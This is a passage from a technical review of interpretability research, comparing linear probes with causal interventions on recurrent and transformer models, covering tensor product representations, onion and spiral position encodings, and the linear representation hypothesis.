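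Another way to limit the risk is to check that the rest of the model's behaviour stays intact, as Giulianelli and colleagues did when they compared its predictions for the other words. Researchers can also use natural pairs of sentences. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs that differ only in the subject's number, such as "The man that the dog bites…" and "The men that the dog bites…", to find internal features that affect the verb. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) intervenes by replacing single items inside the encodings of whole sequences.

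### Perfect probes and weak effects

Experiments from 2026 extend the comparison to larger models and other properties. In several of them, probes were perfectly or almost perfectly accurate, but changing the decoded property had little effect on the output. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe that was 100% accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images. Interventions along the corresponding direction had their largest effect at layer 5, which the probe's accuracy did not distinguish from the other layers.

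*Decodability is Not Causality* tested a probe for whether a statement is true, using a language model instructed to answer deceptively. Removing the whole probe direction reversed 18.1% of the model's answers, compared with about 1% for random features, so the direction does affect the answers, despite what the title suggests. An attempt to break the direction down into simpler features failed. The 16 features closest in direction to the probe reversed only about 6% of answers. Choosing 16 features by how strongly they were active as well as by their direction raised this to 17.6%. A feature with a large weight in the probe may have little effect on the answers if it is rarely active.

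Removing the features that the probe and the model shared lowered accuracy from 40% to 33% and did not make the model more honest. Nearly all the answers that changed went from "True" to "False". The model used something in this direction, but the effect looks more like a general shift towards "False" than a change in what the model represents as true.

An intervention can also show no effect because it is too small or because the outcome is already at its minimum or maximum. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe for truth was 100% accurate, yet shifting the model's vectors along the probe's direction produced no orderly change in the answers. The shifts were at most 8.6% of the vectors' typical length. The model also never answered truthfully in the condition tested, so the experiment could detect only an increase in truthful answers.

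*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examines when in training a readable property begins to affect the output. The study covers six Pythia language models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training and on four kinds of task. Linear probes could read the target property almost perfectly in every model from the first of these points, after 1,000 steps. The models' answers improved much later. In the largest model, a measure of how well the output distinguished right from wrong rose from 0.52, about chance, to 0.91 at the end of training.

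Xun then added a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction and compared the effect with that of adding random vectors of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, the effects were indistinguishable. Adding the probe's vector made the answers worse in four combinations, all from early in training, and improved them in one. With 48 comparisons at this threshold, we would expect about two to differ by chance, so the single improvement is no evidence that moving along the probe's direction had begun to improve the answers.

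The size of the pushes may explain the result. Xun found that the natural component of the vectors along the probe's direction grew up to 57-fold with training and scale, but used the same push sizes throughout. A push of length 1 therefore became smaller relative to that component. Xun reports that stronger pushes within the range tested had no more effect, which makes this explanation less likely but does not exclude it. Scaling the pushes to the natural variation would make the comparison between stages fairer.

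According to the paper's subtitle, representations become readable before they become causal. The data support the early readability, but in most models the causal effect never appeared. Xun's two preregistered tests for a consistent onset time, across model sizes and over training, were both inconclusive. The final models did produce the right answers much more often, so they may have used other directions, or several copies of the property at once. Adding a vector along a single probe direction would not reveal either.

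## Why linear probes work on recurrent encodings, and when they miss what is there

A recurrent network builds its encoding with nonlinear gates and squashing functions, yet a linear probe, which only computes weighted sums of the encoding's numbers, can often recover single words from it. This is probably because many trained networks produce encodings with a simple additive structure. Researchers have tested this explanation by replacing real encodings with sums built from a formula. Related experiments show how a linear probe can miss information that a network has stored and can use.

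### Multiplying words by positions

If a network only added word vectors, "the newt will confuse my yak" and "my yak will confuse the newt" would have the same encoding. In 1987 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed tensor product representations, which multiply each word's vector by a vector for its place before adding the results. He called the word a filler and its place a role. A role can be a position, such as "second word", or a syntactic slot, such as "subject".

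The tensor product f ⊗ r is a grid that contains every entry of the filler vector f multiplied by every entry of the role vector r. The representation of a sentence is the sum of the grids:

E = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

Suppose the fillers are can = (1, 0) and will = (0, 1), and the roles are r₁ = (1, 0) for the first auxiliary and r₂ = (1, 1) for the second. A sentence with "can" first and "will" second gives:

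| Term | Top row of grid | Bottom row of grid |
|---|---|---|
| can ⊗ r₁ | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| will ⊗ r₂ | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Sum | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each role has a readout vector, here u₁ = (1, −1) and u₂ = (0, 1). To read a role, one multiplies each row of the sum by the readout vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products:

- With u₁, the top row gives 1 − 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 1 − 1 = 0. The result is (1, 0), or "can".
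- With u₂, the top row gives 0 and the bottom row gives 1. The result is (0, 1), or "will".

This works because u₁ gives 1 when combined with r₁ and 0 when combined with r₂, while u₂ does the reverse. Each readout therefore recovers only the word in its own role.

The readout is also a linear probe. If we write the grid as the list (1, 0, 1, 1), the probe for the first auxiliary scores "can" as the first number minus the second, and "will" as the third minus the fourth. Any encoding of this form has a perfect linear probe for each role if suitable readout vectors exist.

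Exact readouts exist only if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Adding a third role r₃ = (0, 1) to the example would violate this condition, because r₃ = r₂ − r₁. A readout that gives 1 for r₁ and 0 for r₂ must then give −1 for r₃, so the third word would interfere with the readout of the first. Exact readouts therefore need role vectors with at least as many entries as there are roles.

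### Replacing an encoder with a formula

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, tested whether recurrent networks develop such representations by themselves. They trained GRUs with encodings of 60 numbers on sequences of up to six digits, which most of the networks had to repeat, reverse or rearrange. They then chose a set of roles and fitted the formula

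encoding ≈ WE + b

where E is the grid written as a list. Training finds the filler vectors, the role vectors, and the weights W and constants b that turn the grid into a vector of the right length. Finally, they gave the approximation to the original decoder without retraining it. Substitution accuracy is the share of sequences for which the decoder still produces the whole output correctly.

The fits matched what the condition on role vectors predicts. For a GRU that reversed its input, substitution accuracy was 99% when the role vectors had six entries, one for each possible position. Accuracy fell to 67% with five entries and 14% with three, even though the filler vectors had more entries in those cases.

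Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, extended the test to SRNs and LSTMs. Their networks had 256 hidden units and learned to copy or reverse six-item sequences from a 20-item vocabulary without error. Substitution accuracy averaged 99.97% even though the formula captured only about 94% of the variation in the encodings, so the decoders evidently did not rely on most of what the formula missed.

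They then built linear probes directly from the fitted formula. Each probe approximately undoes W, applies the readout vector for one position, and compares the result with each filler vector. These steps are all linear, so they combine into a single set of weights and constants. One fit provides the probes for all six positions, and these probes share the same filler vectors.

For 33 of the 36 combinations of network, task and position, the constructed probe's accuracy was within 8 percentage points of an ordinary trained probe's. Both also tended to be less accurate at the same positions. This supports the idea that trained probes rely on the additive structure, though it doesn't prove that they find the same weights as the constructed probe.

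A network may not use a structure that a probe can read from its encodings. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* tests whether the network uses it by editing single items in an encoding. To change the last letter of W X C to D, the researchers subtract the fitted product for "C in third place" from the encoding and add the one for "D in third place". A GRU trained to reverse its input should then output D X W instead of C X W. Such edits worked almost every time in GRUs that copied, reversed or interleaved letters.

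The same study tests whether networks combine letters with places or store each combination as an unrelated item. A linear probe would succeed either way, so the researchers withheld some combinations, such as C in third place, when they fitted the formula, and then tested it on sequences that contained them. For the GRUs, the formula did much better than it could have if the combinations were unrelated.

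### Order-based and tree-based roles

Choosing a probe target means choosing a role. A probe for the fourth word tests for the filler of a position counted from the left, while a probe for the main auxiliary tests for the filler of a syntactic slot. Probe results for the question-forming networks were hard to interpret because a linear probe can sometimes recover either target from an encoding organised around the other. Fitting the formula is a stricter test because one set of roles has to account for every word at once.

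McCoy and colleagues compared several sets of roles on their digit networks. Three sets used a digit's position, counted from the left, from the right or from both ends; with both, the last digit of 3116 is "fourth from the left and first from the right". Tree-based roles gave each digit's place in a binary tree built by repeatedly joining the smallest digit to its right-hand neighbour. The last set gave every digit the same role, ignoring position.

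The encoders and decoders could be sequential, working from left to right, or tree-based, following the tree. The table gives substitution accuracy in per cent, averaged over five networks:

| Encoder and decoder | Task | From left | From right | Both ends | Tree | No position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sequential | copy | 87 | 11 | 99 | 25 | 0 |
| Both sequential | reverse | 6 | 99 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
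| Sequential encoder, tree decoder | copy | 5 | 9 | 9 | 88 | 1 |
| Tree encoder, sequential decoder | copy | 71 | 33 | 87 | 53 | 1 |
| Both tree-based | copy | 4 | 7 | 8 | 96 | 1 |
| Both sequential | sort | 90 | 90 | 92 | 89 | 89 |

The encodings of ordinary recurrent networks fit order-based roles, and the task determines which end the roles count from. The decoder influences which roles fit more than the encoder does. A sequential encoder trained with a tree decoder produces tree-based encodings, even though it reads the digits from left to right. A tree encoder trained with a sequential decoder produces encodings that fit order-based roles better than tree-based ones.

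The decoder's influence on the encoding may help explain an earlier result on question formation. Networks with a tree-based encoder and an ordinary decoder usually moved the first auxiliary, so the correct tree seems to have made little difference. If the decoder also shapes the encoding in those networks, a vector built along the tree need not be organised by syntactic slots. The digit experiments can only suggest this explanation, because their trees are arbitrary groupings with no grammatical function.

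Fitting both order-based and syntactic roles to the question-forming networks would be a more direct test than comparing two probes. A good fit would still need careful interpretation because, as *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* notes, a successful formula contains all the information the decoder needs but may also contain distinctions that the network does not make. For example, roles that count from both ends can always reproduce roles that count from the left if the second count is ignored.

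The number of roles does not explain the good fits, however. For the letter sequences in that study, counting from both ends gives 21 roles and defining a letter's role by its two neighbours gives 729, yet the neighbour-based roles always fit worse.

Substitution accuracy can miss information that the decoder does not use. A network that sorts digits does not need their original order, and an approximation of its encoding that ignores position works almost as well as any other. McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the network discards most of the order. But the result would be much the same if the encoding recorded every position and the decoder ignored it. Probes could still read a letter that the task did not require from the LSTMs of Ravichander and colleagues, so one would have to probe the sorting network for positions to learn whether it keeps them.

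Encodings of natural sentences fit the formula less well. McCoy and colleagues tried it on four published sentence encoders, including InferSent, a bidirectional LSTM trained on natural language inference. A classifier that judged inferences was right 84% of the time with InferSent's own encodings, 72% with approximations that used the best set of roles, and 66% with approximations that ignored position. On three other tasks, accounting for position made no clear difference for any encoder.

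McCoy and colleagues suggest that these encodings mainly record which words are present, plus some incomplete information about structure. Tests with matched sentences support the claim about structure. For example, if an encoder represents each word by its position from the left, the difference between the encodings of "I see now" and "I see" should equal the difference between those of "you know now" and "you know". Equations based on positions counted from both ends fit all four encoders best, although equations based on tree-based roles fit one of them almost as well.

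None of the sets of roles tried gave a good approximation of the encodings from Skip-thought, an LSTM trained to predict neighbouring sentences. The inference classifier scored 73% with the real encodings and at most 35% with any approximation. Like a failed probe, this result has several possible explanations. The network may use roles that nobody tried, or its encodings may not have this form at all.

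### When size marks the position

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues describe small GRUs whose encodings are sums whose terms a linear probe cannot separate. These networks give each position its own magnitude rather than its own direction.

The researchers built a toy model of this format in which each item's vector is 0.4 times as large as it would have been one place earlier. With can = (1, 0) and will = (0, 1), the sequence "can will will" becomes

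1 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.16 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.56)

The first number is larger, so the decoder writes "can" and subtracts (1, 0). That leaves (0, 0.56), so it writes "will" and subtracts (0, 0.4). That leaves (0, 0.16), so it writes "will" again. The first item always has the largest number because all later items add up to less than 1. Csordás and colleagues call such encodings "onion representations", since the decoder has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

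All eight sequences of three words have different encodings:

| Sequence | Encoding |
|---|---|
| can can can | (1.56, 0) |
| can can will | (1.40, 0.16) |
| can will can | (1.16, 0.40) |
| can will will | (1.00, 0.56) |
| will can can | (0.56, 1.00) |
| will can will | (0.40, 1.16) |
| will will can | (0.16, 1.40) |
| will will will | (0, 1.56) |

The encoding therefore contains the whole sequence, but a linear probe cannot read all of it. The two numbers always add up to 1.56, so a linear probe can only set one threshold on the first number. A threshold of 0.8 identifies the first word every time. Down the table, the second word changes from "can" to "will", back to "can" and then to "will" again, so the best threshold gets six of the eight right. For the third word, the best threshold gets five right, compared with four for guessing.

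An onion representation is still a tensor product representation, but each role is a single number (1, 0.4 or 0.16). Three roles in one dimension cannot have separate readout vectors. An additive encoding is therefore not enough for a linear probe to succeed, because the positions also need different directions.

Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs to repeat random sequences of up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30. They first looked for a separate linear subspace for each position. They learned a rotation of the encoding and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. To test the assignment, they overwrote the dimensions for some positions with values from another sequence's encoding. If the assignment is right, the decoder should output the new symbols in those positions and leave the others unchanged. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols.

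For the magnitude-based intervention, they learned one vector v for each symbol and a scale sⱼ for each position j. To replace a symbol, they changed the encoding h to

h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (v_new − v_old)

where the scale can shrink exponentially with position. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five networks of each size:

| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
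| Network repeats the sequence exactly | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Swapping subspaces for single positions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Swapping subspaces for neighbouring pairs | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Magnitude-based intervention | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |
| Linear probe | 1 | 1 | 31 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 2 | 4 | 55 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

At the two smallest network sizes, only the magnitude-based intervention works. With 64 units, the intervention's accuracy fell from 87% to 21% when the researchers prevented it from learning how the scale changes with position. The gates provide further evidence, because in a network with 64 units, all the gates that admit new input close gradually and together, so each symbol enters at a smaller scale than the last. In a network with 1,024 units, different gates close sharply at different times, so different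 units preserve different symbols.

The magnitude-based intervention works on the larger networks too, even though they have separate subspaces, so its success alone is not enough to identify the format. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the intervention can imitate the larger networks because their gates also close in order. The case for onion representations in the small networks therefore depends on both the success of this intervention and the failure of the linear ones.

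At 256 units, a linear probe decodes 89% of sequences, but swapping single positions works only 18% of the time. The success of the pair intervention explains the difference. If the network stores pairs, each interior symbol belongs to two of them. A probe can read the symbol from either pair, but changing it correctly requires changing both. Even a very accurate linear probe for each position therefore does not show that the network stores the positions separately.

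The linear probe's score of 1% is lower than the 3.3% chance of guessing a single symbol, so the score must count a sequence as correct only when every symbol is right. A probe that read each symbol correctly half the time, independently of the others, would get all seven symbols in a sequence right only 0.8% of the time. The linear probe may therefore still have recovered the first symbol quite well, as it can in the toy model.

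Lack of space encourages the onion format but does not force it. Giving every combination of 30 symbols and 9 positions its own direction takes 270 directions, far more than 64 units can keep fully separate, whereas an onion needs only 30. But when Csordás and colleagues trained 64-unit GRUs whose decoders did not receive their own previous output, the networks still learned the task, and a linear probe recovered 89% of the sequences. Without that feedback, a decoder cannot easily remove the symbol it has just output, so the network has to store the sequence differently.

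### Rotation in LSTMs and the linear representation hypothesis

Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, looked for the onion format in an LSTM trained to repeat 30,000 English words, sound by sound. They measured how much each sound changed the combined hidden and cell states of the 128-unit encoder. The changes became smaller later in the word, as the onion account predicts. But the same sound changed the state in different directions at different positions, and the directions differed more when the positions were further apart.

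Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a "spiral" format, in which each successive position has a smaller scale and is rotated further. They tested it by replacing one sound in the encoding and checking whether the decoder produced the intended word. The spiral intervention outperformed the original onion intervention and one based on linear subspaces. It used fewer parameters to describe position than the onion intervention, so extra flexibility does not explain its advantage.

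Edits failed more often when the new word would break the sound patterns of English. This suggests that how the network stores positions depends partly on which sequences are likely, an effect that can't be seen in tests with random symbols. Rotation should also make a linear probe's task easier than in a pure onion, where the positions share exactly the same directions.

Csordás and colleagues suspected that similar formats could arise in state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks that compete with transformers, but they tested only GRUs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists no state-space model in its table of evidence for and against linear encodings. Those GRUs are the only recurrent networks among its counterexamples, which also include transformers that represent days of the week as points on a circle.

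The hypothesis in the survey's title is that neural networks represent features as directions. The onion representations contradict the strong version, which covers all features. Lee and colleagues point out that the weak version, which covers only some features, is hard to refute because a counterexample for one feature doesn't rule out linear representations of the others. They argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset.

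A concept can be easy to change by adding a vector to the encoding and still be hard to measure with a linear probe. Onion representations are an example. For a given position and pair of symbols, the magnitude-based intervention always adds the same vector, and it usually works, yet a linear probe cannot read the sequence.

### Interpreting a failed probe

Onion representations are an extreme case, but linear probes also fell short on some of the larger networks that Zhang and McCoy studied. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the trained probe, then that of the constructed probe. Guessing would give 5%.

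| Network and task | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, copy | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 99 | 94 / 87 | 95 / 90 |
| GRU, reverse | 59 / 57 | 86 / 77 | 92 / 85 | 98 / 97 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| LSTM, copy | 100 / 100 | 98 / 95 | 91 / 87 | 87 / 88 | 85 / 72 | 96 / 99 |
| LSTM, reverse | 66 / 76 | 71 / 63 | 75 / 68 | 87 / 83 | 99 / 99 | 100 / 100 |

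The trained probes of the SRNs were almost perfect at every position. In the reversing GRU, the trained probe got the first item wrong 41% of the time. The encoding must still contain that item, because the decoder always wrote it correctly and had no other source for it. The decoder also wrote it correctly in 99.96% of sequences when it received encodings computed from the fitted formula instead of the real ones, so the formula captured nearly everything the decoder needed.

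A linear probe could read every item if the formula were exact and its readout vectors worked perfectly. But the formula leaves about 7% of the variation in the GRU encodings unexplained, and this remainder can obscure an item that contributes little to the vector. The weakest positions are mostly those the decoder writes late, which are at the end of the sequence when copying and at the beginning when reversing. This would be expected if these networks partly resemble an onion, with the items needed last stored at the smallest scale. Measuring each position's contribution, as Momeni and colleagues did for the LSTM, would test this.

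Some of the shortfall may come from the probes themselves. Zhang and McCoy trained each probe for five passes through 40,000 sequences, or fewer than 800 updates. On the first item in the reversing LSTM, the constructed probe scores 10 points higher than the trained one. If both received the same vector, training missed a better linear probe. But the formula for the LSTM covers both the hidden and cell states, while Zhang and McCoy describe the trained probes as taking the hidden state as input, so those probes may not have received the whole encoding.

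A linear probe can also fail because of the choice of labels, even when the information is available in a linear form under different labels. Lee and colleagues describe work by Nanda and colleagues on a transformer trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62% to 75% accurate at classifying pieces as black or white, but reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. A piece's colour depends on whether it is "mine" and on whose turn it is, and neither is enough alone. This is the same kind of combination as the four points in the background section that no linear probe could separate.

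A failed linear probe therefore shows only that this probe, with this training and these labels, did not find the property in this vector. Concluding that the property is absent also requires evidence that the rest of the network cannot recover it. Nobody has provided that evidence for the fourth word in the question-forming GRU with attention.

A more powerful probe can find information that a linear probe misses, but it reveals less about the format of that information. Csordás and colleagues built a probe that reads and removes symbols one at a time, using a small nonlinear network to choose the symbol at each step. It read 97% of sequences from the 64-unit GRUs with onion representations and 96% from the 64-unit GRUs trained without feedback. Only the interventions distinguished the two formats: in the GRUs trained without feedback, the magnitude-based intervention worked only 41% of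 the time, while swapping neighbouring pairs worked 95% of the time.

Interventions face the same problem if they are too flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) compares linear and nonlinear ways of locating a variable inside a network. The nonlinear version scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the network had learned its task well, while the linear version followed the network's performance more closely. The linear version also sometimes scored higher than the network itself, which suggests that it too may have learned part of the task. The researchers were inclined to take the comparison as support for linear encoding, but they could not formally justify this.
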